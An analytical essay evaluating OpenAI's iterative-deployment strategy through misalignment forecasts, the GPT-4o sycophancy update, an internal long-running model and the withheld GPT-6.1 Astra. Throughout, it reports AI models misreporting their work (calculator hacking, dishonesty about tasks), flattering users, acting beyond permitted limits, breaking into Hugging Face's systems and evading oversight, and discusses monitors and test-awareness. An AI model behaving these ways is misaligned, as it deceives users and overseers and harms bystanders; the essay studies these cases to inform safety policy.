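The forecast's largest error, 21-fold, was for calculator hacking, a small deception in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what its developers wanted. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They found in hindsight that their audit would have exposed it before release. A developer who trusted the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have thought the problem was almost solved, when it was about to triple. The team attributes most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, and says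 it has since fixed the difference it mainly suspects.

### What the study says about continuity

The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate stays the same. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

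This gives OpenAI's continuity premise some support. Assuming no change is the crudest version of that premise, and it predicted the rates about as well overall as a simulation that had run the new model. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. But the tie is partly due to flaws in the simulation rather than stability in the models, and the simulation was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by more. Old rates are therefore a tolerable guide when little changes, but a developer cannot use them to foresee the changes it most needs to know about.

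An assessor also cannot assume that a successor is at least as good as its predecessor. GPT-5.4 had a higher measured rate than GPT-5.2 in 13 of the 20 categories, though several of the differences were small.

What users ask seems more stable. Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by changes in what people asked from errors caused by an unrealistic simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. So conversations with one model were a fair sample of conversations with the next, at least for two chatbots in the same series released about three months apart.

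The study doesn't support a stronger claim. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to step changes in capabilities, because new abilities may bring risks that old conversations never trigger. Several of their categories depend on reading the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future models.

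### The first dangerous system

Critics of iterative deployment mainly worry about such a step change. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argue that developers can experiment and correct their mistakes only until an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Their methods then have to work on the first such AI, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

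The argument requires that something relevant to safety changes when capabilities cross a line beyond which mistakes are permanent, so that methods that worked below the line stop working above it. It doesn't require capabilities to jump, because smooth progress could also cross the line.

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, gives an invented example of a temperature sensor with half a million hours of use and no dangerous failure. The plants that use it rarely reach extreme conditions, and when one does, its operators shut the plant down, which restarts the sensor's software. The supplier then fits new chips and sells the sensor to a plant that reaches those extremes every day and keeps running. The sensor fails there about once every two weeks. Its good record had depended on the shutdowns, which nobody had listed as a condition of use. AI models may have avoided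 catastrophe because they were too weak to cause one, which is a similar unlisted condition.

Mowshowitz thinks safety methods are quite likely to stop working at about the same time as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability is a key cause of both. He also disputes that progress has been smooth so far, and counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible breaks. He argues that developers who wait until they can observe harm before reacting to exponential growth will react too late.

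The best reply is that dangerous models are unlikely to appear without weaker ones appearing first. If capability grows in small steps, some models should attempt something harmful before any model can succeed at it, and developers would see the attempts. Calculator hacking is a trivial example of a model misrepresenting what it did, and it was found while the stakes were low. This reply fails if models become good at judging whether an attempt would succeed before they make one that fails. A model with that judgement would behave well until it expected a harmful attempt to succeed, so its clean record would not be evidence that it was safe.

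Deployment simulation partly addresses the worry that models may behave well because they know they are being tested, since they have trouble recognising the simulation as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified about 99% or more of the runs in conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations, close to the 5.4% for real ones. But the typical ChatGPT conversation gives a model no opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so simulating it can't show what the model would do if it had one.

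Work with agents is more relevant here. Williams and colleagues also replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with another model imitating the tools so that the agent could do no real damage. When the imitation had enough information to draw on, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. A lab could use the same technique to test an agent with realistic opportunities to do harm, but only those that the developers had thought of.

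Defenders can also point to the way a lab releases a model, since confidence bootstrapping of the kind Salako and Muhammad describe keeps the first steps small. Mowshowitz accepts a version of this point, and thinks a developer can release more aggressively when it keeps the model on its own servers, because it has better options if something goes wrong. These precautions help against failures that people notice in time and can still reverse, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about failures that people notice too late or can't reverse.

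The dispute would be easier to settle if a lab committed to its forecasts before releasing a model with a new kind of ability. The case for continuity would be stronger if the forecast errors stayed as small as they usually were between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, if new misbehaviour kept appearing in mild forms in weaker models first, and if a repair made in one model held in its successors. The critics' case would be stronger if a serious misbehaviour went from absent to common within one release, if a safeguard that had worked for several models suddenly stopped working, or if models behaved well in every setting except those where they had a real chance of getting away with misbehaviour.

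## Checking whether problems are caught in time and whether society adapts

Even when lessons from one model apply to the next, release makes AI safer only if somebody notices the failures and the developer can undo them and then changes its practices. OpenAI has described two episodes in enough detail to check whether these conditions were met. In April 2025 it released a ChatGPT model that flattered users, and in 2026 it tried out a long-running model inside the company.

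### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

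In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release the update. Its automated tests had looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

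This supports the discovery claim less than it first appears to. The experts had a hint of the problem before release, while the first evidence from real users was misleading because people tend to like being flattered. User ratings had probably also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same misleading preference more precisely. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

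OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but flattery is easy to recognise from a single reply. A weekend of monitoring would not reveal that a user was slowly coming to depend on a chatbot, and a record of use is weak evidence about failures that reviewers cannot recognise. OpenAI could replace the model, but it could not undo anything ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had already done on the model's advice.

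OpenAI did learn that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. It could hardly have learned this in a lab. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about deception or personality block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

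### A long-running model inside OpenAI

The second episode involved a model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the company reported that during limited, monitored internal use the model had acted outside its limits in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the behavior it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it.

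OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not say how many sessions those weeks covered, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

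OpenAI handled this better than the GPT-4o update. It found the problem while few people had access and restored access only after testing the repair. But the test was fairly easy, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of incident. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar point about a later OpenAI model in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily address the underlying cause. OpenAI answers that doing better on tests built from real incidents did lead to safer behaviour in use.

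OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. It supports the discovery claim, but it involved no public release. A lab can therefore learn from use while the public gets no experience of the model, so this kind of success doesn't support the adaptation claim.

Internal use can't reveal every problem, though. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team, however skilled, can uncover the full range of a model's capabilities or risks the way the internet will after release. OpenAI's staff probably would not have discovered how many people wanted personal advice from ChatGPT. But they were well placed to find failures that occur when a model is left to work for a long time, since those depend less on who is using it.

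An unreleased model can still pose risks outside the company that built it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol and that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, also played a key role.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The Hugging Face breach changed how OpenAI trains its models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. It also extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running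 the monitored models.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution, having determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, with stronger protections, and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell slightly short on safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gave two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to push ahead without asking permission,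 sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Both faults are more serious because the model was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons. It also fits the company's May 2025 promise to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal testing, so OpenAI didn't need outside users to find the problem. It may have developed some of those tests in response to failures it had seen earlier in the year. If so, the feedback loop that OpenAI described in 2023 worked as intended.

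OpenAI also called for structured safety documentation before frontier training continues. Such documentation usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, put the burden of proof on the developer, as Brundage wanted.

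A safety case written before training can't include tests of the model itself, so its evidence has to come from earlier models or from smaller training runs, such as those OpenAI is using to decide whether to go ahead with its largest run. This weakness makes the safety case depend on the continuity premise even more than a release decision does.

In 2023, OpenAI said it would change course if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and the events of 2026 do not clearly meet that condition. OpenAI withheld one model and turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level for hacking. Its biggest changes were to training, which the 2023 condition did not cover. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had always said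 it would take action, and the company did act. But because the condition never included a measurement, OpenAI can say it kept its word whether it stops one release or all of them.

The stated reasons for the decision also compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. This standard is not very reassuring, because only requiring each model to be no worse than the last one allows the last one's faults to persist. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes GPT-6 Astra as a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight.

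Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. Barez called it great news but asked for independent oversight, saying such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right, but noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also warned that testing each AI agent alone cannot always predict how a group of them will behave. A lab could find every agent acceptable and still be surprised by what happens when customers run many together.

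### Whether releases leave time to adapt

The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known criticism of the adaptation claim in 2023, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if OpenAI wanted society to adjust gradually, it would release one AI, then wait to release another until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from the first. Instead, it released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. In his view, this was gradual only in that OpenAI was not doing years of research in secret and releasing the results all at once.

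Alexander also argued that releases leave researchers less time by speeding up the AI race. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence in about 2043, but by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. That left researchers eight years instead of 20 to learn to control it, though Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted. He considered the reply that careful developers should build a lead and use it later, when the models are dangerous enough to teach researchers something useful. He doubted that any lead would last, because within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones.

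One test of adaptation is whether the people responsible for a particular task have time to do it before the next large change. This is fairer than requiring society to adapt fully, which is too strict because people are still adapting to the car. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gap between its numbered generations fell from 29 months to 13.

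Large changes also arrive between generations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The change log in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra (2026) shows that OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, 19 days after Astra, and, a week later, a section on always-on agents that run on Astra.

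Lawmakers move much more slowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI was still calling these requirements "emerging" three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers did adapt, and they may well have written better rules because they saw the products first. But if a legislature takes three years to respond to one model, the rules it writes will govern much later models.

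The quicker official responses came after an accident. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. It would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, and Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted an article in which he urges Congress to pass it this year. The Next Web reported that 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the breach. These responses fit what Alexander called the fire alarm argument, that a frightening but limited incident will prompt a serious response while there is still time. They give less support to OpenAI's version, in which people adjust by using the products, because an unreleased model was partly responsible for the breach.

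Adaptation seems most plausible when a lab gives early access to people who know what they need to do with it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic had similarly offered its Mythos Preview model to a chosen group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The way to judge these head starts is to count the serious flaws the companies fixed before access widened.

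Defenders of iterative deployment reply that secrecy would be worse. If labs kept their best models to themselves until the models were very powerful, legislators, employers and security teams would have to deal with everything at once. That is a strong objection to secret development, but labs can tell people about a model without selling it to them. In its July account of its long-running model, OpenAI warned other developers about a new kind of failure while only a few people could use the model. Reading about an AI is a poor substitute for using it, but it may be enough for a regulator or a security team.

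### Proposals for a slower pace

By autumn 2026 some lab leaders had moved closer to Alexander's position. In September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The two companies had disagreed in public a month earlier, when, Axios reported, OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. A lab that pauses alone risks falling behind, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

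Amodei later proposed a way around this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require all frontier labs to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The compulsory 60-day delay is meant to fill a gap in the continuity premise, which sets no minimum time between steps. It would keep them apart even if AI sped up the research. Sixty days is more than twice the time OpenAI took between its warning about Astra and the release. Evaluators and security teams could do a lot in that time, but legislators and employers could not. The delay would also apply to work inside the labs, so it would give the public more time to adapt only if the labs disclosed what they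 had built.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that slowing down "isn't the point" and that governments, rather than AI companies, should lead in setting enforceable rules. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown, but he thought the hard part was deciding how to use the time and how to have third parties evaluate the models without companies capturing regulation for their own benefit.

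### Risks that people did not accept

Even a well-paced release exposes people to risks that somebody else has chosen for them. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jasper Jackson argued that OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra and deserved credit for it, but that a private company should not be the one deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product to the public.

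The objection applies to users as well as the public. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so people who asked ChatGPT for advice that weekend had no reason to think they were testing anything new. The opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed afterwards would partly answer this, because the people testing a new version would have volunteered.

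Bystanders are harder to protect, because they can't opt out of a product they don't use. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, and no warning to ChatGPT's users would have helped it. Societies accept some risk to bystanders from most useful technologies, including cars, but they don't let carmakers alone decide how much risk is acceptable. Baronchelli also drew a comparison with carmakers, noting that nobody would debate whether one should sell a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail.
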